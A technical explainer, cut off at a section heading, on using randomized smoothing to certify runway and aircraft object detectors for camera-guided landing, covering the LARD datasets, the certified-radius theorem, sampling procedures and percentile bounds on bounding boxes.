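# Randomized smoothing for high-resolution runway and aircraft detectors

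## The landing task, object detectors and small changes to an image

Randomized smoothing is a method for putting a mathematical guarantee on a neural network's output. It adds fresh random noise to each of many copies of an image, runs the network on all of them, and takes a vote or a median of the results. The share of noisy copies that lead to a given answer can change only slowly as the image changes, so one can calculate how large a change would move the combined answer past a stated limit. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked this out for image classifiers, which give a whole image a single label, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

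A camera-guided landing needs a different kind of network, an object detector, which draws boxes around a runway or around other aircraft in images of a million pixels or more. It is not obvious what smoothing can guarantee about a box, how large a change to the image that guarantee can cover, or how much computing each frame then takes.

### The view on final approach

Airliners can already land automatically, but Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2025) point out in *LARD* that the existing systems are expensive to install and maintain and reduce the number of landings an airport can handle per hour. A camera on the aircraft could supply some of the same guidance. To support research on this, Ducoffe and colleagues released LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), a public dataset of runway images from the viewpoint of a camera in the aircraft's nose. Most come from Google Earth Studio,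 which supplied 14,433 training images of 32 runways and 2,221 test images of 79 runways. Another 103 test images are frames from videos of real landings. Distances to the runway's aiming point, a marking about 300 m beyond the start of the runway, range from 3 nautical miles (5.6 km) down to 0.08 nautical miles (about 150 m).

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) extended the dataset to about 110,000 images from five virtual globes and flight simulators, and added airports with several runways in view at once. The images cover the landing approach from 6,000 m to 280 m before the landing threshold, the line where the usable runway begins.

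The input dimension, d, is the number of values in an image. LARD 2.0 images measure 1024×1024 pixels with three colour channels, so d is 3.1 million. The original LARD images measure 2448×2048 once the user crops off the watermark strips, so d is 15 million. The largest real frames measure 3840×2160, which brings d to 25 million.

The runway takes up little of the image for most of the approach. In a sample scenario from LARD 2.0, the camera has a 60° field of view, and by simple camera geometry an object w metres wide at a distance of D metres covers about 887·w/D pixels. For a runway 45 m wide and 3,000 m long, with a level camera and a 3° descent, the box around the runway is about 7 pixels wide and 16 high at 6,000 m. At 280 m it is roughly 143 by 89, still little more than 1% of the frame. The runway spreads over the lower half of the image only in the last four seconds or so before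 the threshold, at 70 m/s. Ducoffe and colleagues report a similar imbalance in their data, where the vast majority of boxes cover more than 25×25 pixels but very few are large.

Other aircraft are even harder to detect. Aircraft above the horizon first appear at a size of about one pixel, smaller than most of the bits of cloud that cause false alarms (*A Novel Technique for Rejecting Non-Aircraft Artefacts*, 2019). With the same camera as above, a light aircraft with an 11 m wingspan, seen head-on, is one pixel wide at about 10 km and only 20 pixels wide at 500 m.

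In the landing system that Bougacha and colleagues assume, the computer uses the detector's box to crop the image around the runway. A second stage then finds features such as the four runway corners inside the crop, and a last stage calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from them. If the box misses part of the runway, the later stages never receive the pixels they need.

### From an image to a list of boxes

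A detector does not look for one box. It proposes a great many and then throws most of them away. In the common "anchor-based" designs, such as SSD and several versions of YOLO, the image carries a fixed grid of reference boxes, the anchors. Brückner, Mercado and colleagues (2026), in *IoUCert*, break the process into steps:

1. For every anchor the network outputs four offsets, along with scores for the class of object ("runway", say) and for its confidence that there is an object there at all. Many authors call this last number the objectness score.
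2. A fixed formula applies the offsets to the anchor, which gives a box with centre (cx, cy), width w and height h. Its corners are then (cx − w/2, cy − h/2) and (cx + w/2, cy + h/2).
3. Post-processing removes weak and duplicate boxes.

The usual method for the third step is non-maximum suppression (NMS). It first discards every box whose objectness score is below a threshold. It then moves the highest-scoring box to the output list and deletes the remaining boxes that overlap it heavily, repeating this until no boxes remain.

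A detector outputs a list of labelled boxes whose length depends on the image, which complicates any guarantee. A slight change to the image can move a box by a pixel, push a box's score below the threshold so that it disappears, or reverse the ranking of two overlapping boxes so that a different one is kept. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), who built the first smoothed detector in *Detection as Regression*, also had to handle boxes whose order changed from one noisy copy of the image to the next.

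### Scoring the boxes

Intersection over union (IoU) is the standard measure of how well a predicted box matches the true box. It is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and it runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Suppose the true box around a distant runway measures 20×20 pixels and the predicted box is the right size but 4 pixels too far right. The boxes share 16×20 = 320 pixels and together cover 400 + 400 − 320 = 480, so the IoU is 0.67. The same error on a 200×200 box would give an IoU of 0.96, so an error of a few pixels lowers the IoU much more for small objects than for large ones.

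Average precision (AP) turns this into a score for a whole test set. One first fixes an IoU threshold above which a box counts as correct, then goes down the detections from the most to the least confident, tracking precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found so far). Here is a made-up test set with three real runways and four detections, at a threshold of 0.5:

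| Detection | Confidence | IoU | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.80 | yes | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.67 | yes | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| C (a taxiway) | 0.60 | 0 | no | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.55 | yes | 3/4 | 3/3 |

AP is the area under the precision-recall curve. Each correct detection adds a third to the recall, so AP = (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3, or about 92%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 leaves only detection A correct, which cuts AP to 33% even though the boxes are unchanged.

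The threshold matters just as much on real runways. A YOLOv8 detector that Bougacha and colleagues trained on LARD 2.0 scores 96.7% at a threshold of 0.5 and 81.2% at 0.75. (Many authors write mAP, the mean of AP over all classes of object. With runways as the only class the two are the same.)

### Changes made on purpose

An adversarial change is an alteration to an image that is computed to make a network fail and is usually too small for a person to notice. The attacker looks for the most damaging change within a size limit. Attacks on detectors can remove boxes, add detections of objects that aren't there, swap labels or move boxes out of position.

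A norm measures the size of a change to an image as a single number, and the "permitted size" is a limit on that number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any pixel, while the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In a grey image of four pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), changing the pixels by +0.1, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.1 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 and an ℓ2 norm of √(4 × 0.01) = 0.2. Changing only one pixel, by 0.2, gives the same ℓ2 norm but doubles the ℓ∞ norm. An ℓ2 limit therefore lets an attacker choose between a faint change everywhere and a stronger one in a few places, while an ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each pixel separately. Smoothing with Gaussian noise, the method discussed here, gives its guarantees in the ℓ2 norm.

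In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) show that small changes to an image can break a runway detector. They trained an ordinary SSD detector on LARD 2.0 at 1024×1024 pixels, and it reached an AP of 95.1% at an IoU threshold of 0.5. They then attacked 1,000 test images with full knowledge of the network, limiting the change to each image to an ℓ2 norm of 1.0. AP fell to 1.6% when the attack targeted box positions, 2.6% when it targeted class scores, 4.3% when it created false runways, and 16.0% when it made real runways disappear.

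An ℓ2 change of 1.0 spread evenly over 3.1 million values alters each by 0.00056, about a seventh of one step on a 256-step brightness scale. But an attacker has no reason to spread the change evenly, and concentrating it on the 7-by-16-pixel box of a runway at 6,000 m allows about 14 steps per value. Brightening the entire image by 1% of full scale is harmless, but has an ℓ2 norm of nearly 18. The norm is therefore a poor measure of the changes weather causes, although it is a reasonable measure of what a digital attacker might do.

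### Defences with a proof and without one

The evidence for most defences is that the network withstood the attacks it was tested on. Li, Angelov and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection*, trained a network on pairs of clean and attacked LARD images. Its average error in estimating six quantities, such as distance and pitch, was 19.5% on clean synthetic images and 21.4% on attacked ones. This small difference is little evidence of robustness to other attacks, because they used the same seven attack algorithms for training and testing.

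Lébé and colleagues tried a defense less tied to particular attacks, limiting how much most layers of the network can amplify a change in their input. AP rose from 1.6% to 20.3% under the attack on box positions and from 16.0% to 47.7% under the vanishing attack, with almost no loss on clean images. This too is an empirical result, as they acknowledge. They left the branch that computes the boxes unconstrained, and a stronger attack might do more damage.

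A proof covers every change within the limit, including those from attacks that nobody has invented yet. Formal verification is one way to get such a proof. It computes bounds on the network's output over all permitted images. Brückner and colleagues did this for runway detectors, against changes in brightness and contrast and, for one detector, motion blur. When the proof fails, the method can return a counterexample. In one of theirs, the change reduces the IoU of the predicted runway box from 0.89 to 0.11. However, their images had at most 128×128 pixels, a sixty-fourth as many as a LARD 2.0 image, and only one runway each.

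Smoothing avoids the size problem because it only needs to run the network, not analyze its internals. Each run on one image is called a forward pass. The resulting guarantee covers the smoothed version of the network rather than the original. *Position* (2025), a critical paper on certified robustness, describes how smoothing a classifier creates a new, smoothed classifier, which receives the certificate. For detectors, the original network is called the base detector, and the smoothed detector is the whole procedure of adding noise, running the base detector many times and taking the median or vote. An aircraft would have to use this procedure in flight to benefit from the proof. Because the noise is random, there is also a small chance that a given certificate is false. The user sets this failure probability, α, in advance.

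### Two meanings of "certified"

"Certified" is used above in its mathematical sense: for a given image, no change smaller than a stated size can alter the output beyond a stated bound. The largest such size is the certified radius, ε.

In aviation, "certification" means that an authority, such as the FAA in the United States or EASA in Europe, has approved a system for use. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) uses the word in this sense when it presents its method as a step towards certifying such systems. The method provides calibrated error estimates and a check that rejects faulty outputs in flight, but no proof about altered images. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) also hope to prepare the way for certification in aerospace. They use conformal prediction, which calculates from labelled examples how far to enlarge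 the predicted boxes so that they contain the runway at a chosen rate. This statistical guarantee holds only for images like the examples, so it does not cover attacked images.

Approval also covers much more than the detector's behaviour on any one image. Daedalean's *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (2021), a company's report on its own landing system, has separate sections on data coverage, recognising inputs unlike the training data, filtering the position estimates and tracking the runway. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) treats the camera as one source of guidance next to GPS and the radio-based instrument landing system, and includes checks on whether the detected corners make geometric sense. A robustness certificate for an image might become one piece of evidence for approval, but it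 could not replace approval.

### What exists for runways and aircraft

Nobody seems to have published a smoothed runway or aircraft detector. Searches up to December 2026 that combined smoothing with runways, landing, aircraft, drones and pose estimation found none. They did not separately cover satellite imagery or the cameras that help drones avoid other traffic, so an example could exist in those fields. The July 2026 review of certified detection by Lébé and colleagues also suggests there are none. The only runway detector it lists with a certificate, by Nirala and Sarkar in 2025, uses interval bounds, a form of formal verification, and works on 128×128 crops.

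Other proofs for landing systems also don't use smoothing. *VerifIoU* (2024), from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, bounds the lowest IoU that a permitted change can cause. *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* (2023) bounds the aircraft's position directly, without using a bounding box. It uses a hand-designed network that filters out everything in the image except the runway.

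The closest smoothed systems were built for other tasks. Chiang and colleagues smoothed detectors for everyday photographs by taking the median of each box coordinate. *COMMIT* (2024) computes a smoothed box and a guaranteed minimum IoU for systems that merge data from several sensors. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models* (Miri Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, 2024) extends smoothing to networks that output continuous numbers and tests it on locating a camera from pictures of street landmarks, perhaps the closest of these tasks to navigation.

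All of them take a lot of computation. Lébé and colleagues note that the median method took 2,000 forward passes for one smoothed detection. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) say that certifying a classifier's answer usually takes tens of thousands of passes per image.

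## How added noise gives a classifier a guaranteed radius

A smoothed detector's guarantee about a box comes from guarantees about yes/no questions, such as whether a crop of the image contains a runway. An ordinary network, the base classifier f, takes the crop and outputs yes or no.

### A vote among noisy copies

The smoothed classifier, g, returns the answer that f gives most often on noisy copies of the crop. Each value in each copy gets its own random noise, drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If f answers "yes" on 99% of all possible noisy copies, then g answers "yes" and the vote share, pA, is 0.99. Nobody can compute pA exactly for a real network, but we will treat it as known for now.

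The noise is far larger than the changes it guards against. In a colour crop of 224×224 pixels, noise with σ = 0.25 has an ℓ2 norm of about 97, while practical certified radii at this noise level are below 1. But almost all of that noise is perpendicular to the attacker's change. Along any single direction, its standard deviation is only 0.25, which sets the scale of the radius.

### The worst network that fits the vote

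Now suppose an attacker adds a change δ to the crop. The noisy copies scatter around a new centre, at a distance ‖δ‖ (the ℓ2 norm of δ) from the old one, and the share of "yes" answers may fall. How far it falls depends on f, which may have millions of parameters. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter avoid analysing f in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Among all classifiers with the same vote share on the original crop, they find the one whose "yes" share would fall most. If "yes" keeps its majority for that classifier, it keeps it for f too.

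The worst classifier must answer "yes" on a share pA of the original cloud of noisy images, but any images can make up that share. The most damaging choice is the images with the lowest ratio of new to old frequency when the cloud moves by δ. Moving a Gaussian cloud makes the images ahead of it more common and those behind it rarer, and the ratio depends only on how far along the direction of δ an image lies. The worst classifier therefore answers "yes" on the half-space behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and "no" in front of it. This argument is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to tell which of two distributions a sample came from.

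With a flat boundary, only one dimension matters. Write Φ(z) for the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above the mean, and Φ⁻¹ for the reverse calculation: Φ(1.28) = 0.90, so Φ⁻¹(0.90) = 1.28. For a share pA of the cloud to lie behind the boundary, the boundary must be a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) ahead of the original crop. The attacker's change moves the centre of the cloud ‖δ‖ closer to it, which leaves a "yes" share of

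Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This is above one half until the centre reaches the boundary. The answer of g therefore cannot change while ‖δ‖ is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(pA),

which is the certified radius. Take σ = 0.25 and pA = 0.99, which puts the boundary 0.58 away. After a change of norm 0.3, at least 87% of the noisy copies still give "yes". After a change of 0.5 at least 63% do, and a tie is possible only at 0.58. An attacker with that much to spend could alter a single value by 0.58 of full scale, or a hundred values by about 15 brightness steps each.

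An earlier guarantee for smoothing was much looser. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, borrowed from the mathematics that limits how much a published result can reveal about any one record in a database. They treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. The table compares the two formulas, by calculation, for a yes/no question at σ = 0.25:

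| Vote share pA | Φ⁻¹(pA) | Certified radius | Radius from Lecuyer and colleagues' formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 0.77 | 0.14 |

The older formula gives a radius of at most 0.57σ, however lopsided the vote. The newer one has no upper limit, but its radius grows slowly. Cutting the "no" votes from 10% to 1% adds 0.26 to the radius, and cutting them again to 0.1% adds only 0.19.

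The other way to get a larger radius is to add more noise, which works only if f can still recognise a runway through it. Cohen and colleagues tested several noise levels on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 categories. With σ = 0.25, they classified 67% of unaltered images correctly, and 49% both correctly and with a radius of at least 0.5. To certify a radius of 3.0 they needed σ = 1.00, which reduced accuracy on unaltered images to 44%, and only 12% of images were both correct and certified at that radius. They trained these networks on noisy images. The theorem holds for any f, but a network trained without noise will usually give a poor vote.

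When there are more than two possible answers, the radius also depends on the share of the runner-up, pB:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Suppose f sorts crops into runway, taxiway and neither, with vote shares of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. At σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.23. Combining the two losing answers into "not a runway" raises pB to 0.20 and lowers the radius to 0.21. With only two answers, pB = 1 − pA. Since Φ⁻¹(1 − pA) = −Φ⁻¹(pA), the formula then reduces to σΦ⁻¹(pA).

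### How cautious the radius is

Guaranteeing a radius larger than R requires knowing more about f than its vote shares. For any change bigger than R, the half-space classifier has exactly the observed vote shares on the original crop, but its smoothed answer flips.

If f has a flat boundary between "yes" and "no", R is the exact distance to it. Most networks don't have a flat boundary, and R can then be far too small. For example, f might output "no" in a thin slab centred on the crop and "yes" everywhere else, with the slab containing 49% of the noise. Moving the crop in any direction either leaves the "yes" share unchanged or moves noise out of the slab, so the share never drops below 51%. The smoothed classifier therefore outputs "yes" everywhere, but the formula certifies a radius of only 0.006 at σ = 0.25.

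Experiments suggest a more modest gap. According to *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026), the true robustness of classifiers is often at least twice the certified radius. In its own test, on networks that output numbers, the smallest damaging change an attack found was on average 3.4 times the certified radius. That average covers 82 test images and leaves out 18 on which the attack found no damaging change within its search range. It is only a rough guide to how loose the certificates are, because a better attack might have found smaller changes.

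Extra information about f can close some of the gap. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) uses the network's confidence scores as well as its votes. Suppose f gives "runway" a confidence of 0.55 on every noisy copy. If we know every score, we can guarantee that no change to the image will lower the average. If we knew only the average, we would have to allow for f giving a confidence of 1 to the 55% of copies in a half-space and 0 to the rest, in which case a change of about 0.03 (at σ = 0.25) could bring the average below 0.5.

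The radius formula needs only the classifier's votes. According to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), this "black-box" property lets smoothing apply to any classifier without modification.

### How fast the vote can change

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, gave a shorter proof that turns the theorem into a kind of speed limit. Let p(x) be the share of "yes" answers among noisy copies of a crop x. For any change δ,

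|Φ⁻¹(p(x + δ)) − Φ⁻¹(p(x))| ≤ ‖δ‖/σ.

A function is Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Here the function is Φ⁻¹(p(x)) and the multiple is 1/σ.

The proof again uses the half-space classifier. As the noise cloud moves, this classifier loses votes faster than any other with the same vote share, at a rate equal to the height of the bell curve at the boundary divided by σ. Converting p to Φ⁻¹(p) divides this rate by the same height, so Φ⁻¹(p) falls by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. The smoothed answer can change only when p falls to one half, where Φ⁻¹(p) is zero, so an attacker must move the input a distance of at least σΦ⁻¹(pA).

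The conversion is useful because it allows a larger radius. Salman and colleagues also derived a limit on how fast p itself can change, but the radius it gives never exceeds 0.63σ, even for a unanimous vote.

The bounds for boxes use this form of the result because it limits how far the vote can shift in either direction, from any starting point. For example, the vote might be on whether the left edge of the box is to the left of column 400. If the answer is yes on exactly half the noisy copies, then at σ = 0.25 a change of norm 0.1 cannot take that share below 34% or above 66%. Chiang and colleagues built their guarantee for box coordinates from yes-or-no questions of this type.

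### Estimating the vote

In practice, pA has to be estimated from a finite number of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues give two procedures. The first, PREDICT, returns an answer without a radius. It runs f on n noisy copies and tests whether the most common answer's lead over the runner-up could plausibly be due to chance, treating each vote for one of the two as a fair coin toss. If it could, PREDICT abstains, returning no answer. With 100 copies and a failure probability α of 0.001, PREDICT answers a yes/no question only if the split is at least 67 to 33.

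CERTIFY returns both an answer and a radius:

1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies (100 in the original experiments) and take the most common answer as a guess.
2. Run f on a larger, fresh set of copies (100,000 in those experiments) and count how often the guess comes up.
3. From that count, calculate a lower confidence bound on pA: a number that the true share exceeds with probability at least 1 − α.
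4. If the bound is above one half, return the guess with the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second set has to be fresh because an answer that led the first set by luck would have an inflated count there. For step 3 they use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is exact for counts of this kind. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) still uses it. If the second set has only 1,000 copies and f answers "yes" on 990 of them, the lower bound on pA with α = 0.001 is about 0.976. The certified radius at σ = 0.25 is then 0.49, compared with 0.58 for a true share of 0.99, and using more copies narrows this gap.

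The failure probability α is the chance that the noise samples lead CERTIFY to return a radius that is too large for the crop, not the chance that an attack succeeds or that the answer is wrong. When the lower bound on pA is valid, the guarantee holds for every change within the radius. At α = 0.001, the expected number of false certificates is at most one per thousand crops, provided that attackers cannot predict the noise.

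*LipNeXt* (2026), which develops a competing method without random sampling, argues that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% is unacceptable in security-critical uses, and that lowering it takes significantly more noisy copies. The objection to the error rate is fair if the application needs an absolute guarantee, but the claim about extra copies seems overstated for moderate radii. In the example with 990 "yes" answers out of 1,000, reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the radius from 0.49 to about 0.46, with no extra copies. Cohen and colleagues also found that their ImageNet results were not very sensitive to α.

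### Abstaining, by chance or by attack

Abstention is fairly rare on ordinary images. With σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, PREDICT abstained on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 noisy copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Most of the abstentions at 100 copies were on images the smoothed classifier would have misclassified. *Robust Privacy* (2026) warns that certified results must still report abstentions, since leaving them out overstates the guarantee.

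An attacker can make abstention much more common without leaving the certified radius. For the earlier crop with a vote share of 0.99 and a radius of 0.58, a change of norm 0.56 lowers the share to 53% in the worst case. The majority is still "yes", as the theorem guarantees, but PREDICT with 100 copies needs 67 votes and would abstain more than 99% of the time. Cohen and colleagues point out this weakness and suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the vote keeps a comfortable margin. For instance, requiring a share of at least 80% reduces the radius from 0.58 to 0.37, and PREDICT would almost never abstain within that smaller radius.

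This matters most when a system computes certificates while it is running. In *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) study attacks that make a certifier abstain. Each abstention sends the decision to a fallback, such as a human operator, so an attacker who can trigger abstentions at will can force the fallback to handle every decision. By tampering with 1% of the training data, they reduced the share of certified answers by up to 95 percentage points. The certifiers they attacked don't use smoothing, so that figure does not carry over, but a system that uses smoothing still needs a fallback that can cope alone. On an approach, this could be another source of guidance or a pilot who is ready to take over.

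### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate doesn't show that the answer is correct. If f mistakes a taxiway for a runway on 99% of the noisy copies, the wrong answer gets the same radius, 0.58, as a correct one would. A classifier that labeled every image "runway" would be perfectly robust but useless. The radius also doesn't reflect the network's confidence, because, as Kumar and colleagues note, a vote cast with 51% confidence counts the same as one cast with 99%.

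The certificate covers only g, not f, and only changes within the radius. It guarantees nothing about larger changes, which can even lead g to give a wrong answer with its own certificate. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) produced such "spoofed" certificates using changes with a large norm. Slightly brightening, shifting or rotating an image can also change it by a large norm.

The guarantee also depends on the code that implements it. Tobler et al. (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found an error in a published certifier of another type. The certifier approved any output whose scores were all equal, whatever the radius, and an attacker with access to the network could search for inputs that produced such outputs. Smoothing needs less code than most certifiers, but a mistake in the noise or the confidence bound would be just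 as serious.

In *Position*, Andrew Cullen and colleagues use limits like these to argue more broadly that certified robustness does not yet imply security. Their main argument is that certificates exist for attacked images as well as clean ones, so an operator can't tell from the existence of a certificate whether an attack took place. They add that an attacker who can see the certificates can use them to guide the search for a damaging change. They also warn that the word "guaranteed" may lead people to neglect other protections, and they worry that the result will be "security theater".

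The main argument is correct, but it matters less if there is a limit on what the attacker can do. Suppose no attacker can make a change larger than 0.3, and the crop that reaches the computer gets a certificate with a radius of 0.5. The original crop is at most 0.3 away and therefore inside the radius, so g gives the same answer on both. The operator still doesn't know whether there was an attack, but does know that any attack made no difference to the answer. The certificate doesn't show whether g tends to be right on clean crops, but one can measure that on labelled test images. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed using certificates either to act only on certified answers or to calculate a minimum accuracy under attack for a whole test set.

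*Position* accepts that the answer is safe from an attacker who stays within the limit. But that limit is an assumption about the attacker, which no certificate can check. Relying on certificates in flight also requires the clean crop to have a radius larger than the norm of the attack. Under the bound on how fast the vote can change, an attack of norm 0.3 can reduce the radius at the altered crop by up to 0.3. The clean crop therefore needs a radius of 0.6 to guarantee at least 0.3 after the attack, before allowing for sampling error.

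## Guaranteed bounds for box coordinates and other numbers

A classifier can take a vote because many noisy copies of an image give the same answer. But a box coordinate is a number, so a detector may put the left edge of a runway at a slightly different pixel column on every copy. One can combine those columns with an average, a median or something in between, and the strength of the guarantee depends heavily on this choice.

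### Why the average gives a weak guarantee

The classifier result extends to the average of any output with known limits. Suppose a coordinate always lies between l and u, and its average over the noisy copies is m. After any image change of norm up to ε, the new average lies between the two values of

l + (u − l) · Φ(Φ⁻¹((m − l)/(u − l)) ± ε/σ).

Chiang and colleagues derived this bound from the work of Salman and colleagues, but rejected it for boxes because it is too loose. Their experiments use σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, so ε/σ is 1.44. At that ratio, if an edge's average position is column 500 in an image 1,000 pixels wide, the bound allows the average to move anywhere between columns 75 and 925.

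The bound is this wide because it uses only the average, so it has to cover the half-space worst case again. A detector that outputs 0 on one side of a flat boundary and 1,000 on the other can also average 500, and a change of norm 0.36 could push its average to 925.

The width of the bounds also depends on where the object is in the frame. An edge whose average position is column 950 gets bounds of 581 and 999, which are less than half as far apart. When an aircraft is lined up with the runway, the runway appears near the middle of the frame, where the bounds are widest.

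Even without an attacker, the average can be a poor answer. Suppose an airport has two parallel runways, and the detector puts the left edge at column 300 on 60% of the copies and at column 700 on the rest. The average is column 460, which is probably grass, while the median is column 300, which is on a runway.

### Percentile smoothing

Chiang and colleagues therefore replaced the average with percentiles. The p-th percentile of a coordinate over all noisy copies of image x, written h_p(x), is the smallest value y such that at least a share p of the outputs are at or below y. (They define lower bounds slightly differently, which matters only when many outputs have exactly the same value.) The smoothed coordinate is the median, h_50%(x).

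Their lemma says that for every change δ with norm below ε, h_p(x + δ) stays between two other percentiles of the outputs on the original image:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ).

For the median, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is zero, so the two percentiles are Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ). With ε/σ = 1.44 these are the 7.5th and the 92.5th. The proof turns the coordinate into a yes/no question:

1. Let u be the 92.5th percentile of the left edge on the original image. Ask of each noisy copy whether the left edge is at or to the left of u. By the definition of u, at least 92.5% of the answers are "yes".
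2. An image change of norm ε lowers Φ⁻¹ of the "yes" share by at most ε/σ, which is the limit on how fast a vote can change. Here it starts at 1.44 or higher and falls by at most 1.44, so it ends at zero or above, and at least half the answers are still "yes".
3. If at least half of the edges are at or to the left of u, the median is too.

The same argument with "at or to the right of" gives the lower bound.

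This bound doesn't need the limits l and u. Its width depends on how much the outputs vary under noise, so a detector with steadier outputs gets a tighter guarantee. If a coordinate is normally distributed under noise with a standard deviation of s pixels, its median can move by at most s·ε/σ pixels. An attacker can move a coordinate that responds linearly to the image by exactly that much, so the bound can't be tightened in that case.

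In the example with parallel runways, the bounds on the left edge run from 300 to 700. They are this wide because, by the vote formula, a change of norm 0.06 could be enough to move the median from one runway to the other.

### Bounds from a finite number of copies

A real system has only n sorted outputs, K₁ ≤ K₂ ≤ … ≤ Kₙ. It needs one that is almost certainly at or above the true 92.5th percentile, whose value it doesn't know. The q-th sorted output is too low only if at least q of the n outputs fall below the true percentile, and each has at most a 92.5% chance of doing so. With p = 0.925, the probability that K_q is high enough is therefore at least

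Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to q − 1,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i outputs from n. The system uses the smallest q for which this sum reaches the required confidence. (Chiang and colleagues print the sum from 1 to q. This seems to be a slip, and it shifts the answer by one place.)

With their settings of 2,000 copies and 99.999% confidence, the upper bound is roughly the 1,900th sorted value and the lower bound roughly the 100th. The sample's 92.5th percentile would be the 1,850th value, so the upper bound is about 50 places higher to allow for sampling error. The method makes no assumption about how the outputs are distributed, and its confidence level is exact for any sample size.

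A box has four coordinates and therefore eight such bounds. The chance that at least one fails is at most 8 × 0.00001, or 0.00008, even though all eight are computed from the same noisy copies.

### The worst box within the bounds

Suppose, for illustration, that noise scatters each edge of a runway box in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 pixels. The median of each edge can then move by at most 2 × 1.44 = 2.9 pixels.

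To turn these bounds into a minimum IoU, Chiang and colleagues place each edge at one end of its range, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible boxes, and take the lowest IoU among them. No other box within the bounds can have a lower IoU, because moving a single edge across its range raises the IoU until that edge meets the true edge and then lowers it, which puts the minimum at one of the ends. If the ranges of two opposite edges overlap, the box can shrink to nothing and the minimum IoU is zero.

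Take a box 40 pixels wide and 20 high whose median position is exactly right. Many of the 16 boxes are mirror images of each other, so there are only nine different cases. The table gives the IoU of each, by calculation, with the number of boxes in brackets:

| | Top and bottom move inwards | Top and bottom move the same way | Top and bottom move outwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right move inwards | 0.61 (1) | 0.65 (2) | 0.69 (1) |
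| Left and right move the same way | 0.63 (2) | 0.66 (4) | 0.68 (2) |
| Left and right move outwards | 0.65 (1) | 0.66 (2) | 0.68 (1) |

The worst-case IoU is 0.61, when all four edges move inwards. For a box of 12 by 6 pixels, the same movement leaves a box 6.2 pixels wide and 0.2 pixels high, and the IoU falls to 0.02. A square box needs sides of about 20 pixels to keep the worst-case IoU at 0.5.

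These figures use the true percentiles. With 2,000 copies, the 1,900th sorted value lies about 3.3 pixels from the median instead of 2.9. That lowers the larger box's worst IoU to about 0.56 and the smaller box's to zero.

*VerifIoU* also derives IoU bounds from coordinate bounds, but it gets the coordinate bounds by formal verification instead of by adding noise. Its runway test used 40 synthetic images of Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather, at distances of 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles from the runway.

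*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) points out that the predicted box should fully enclose the runway, because estimates of the aircraft's position become unreliable when fewer than three runway corners are visible. A minimum IoU does not guarantee this, so the paper adds a second measure, the share of the true box that the predicted box covers, and requires it to be 100%. In the table, the box with all edges moved outwards meets this requirement with an IoU of 0.68, while the box with an IoU of 0.69 cuts off both sides of the runway.

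The percentile bounds can help with enclosure because the lemma works in both directions. If the camera image is an attacked version of some clean image, and the two differ by less than ε, then bounds computed on the attacked image also contain the median box for the clean one. Cropping to the outermost bounds therefore keeps everything that the smoothed detector would have boxed without the attack. For the 40-by-20 box, this crop is about 47 by 27 pixels. For the 12-by-6 box, it is about 19 by 13, which is more than three times the area of the box but still small. A box far too small for a useful IoU certificate can therefore still get a useful crop. Labelled images are needed to check whether the clean median box contained the whole runway.

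### Four edges and a single attacker

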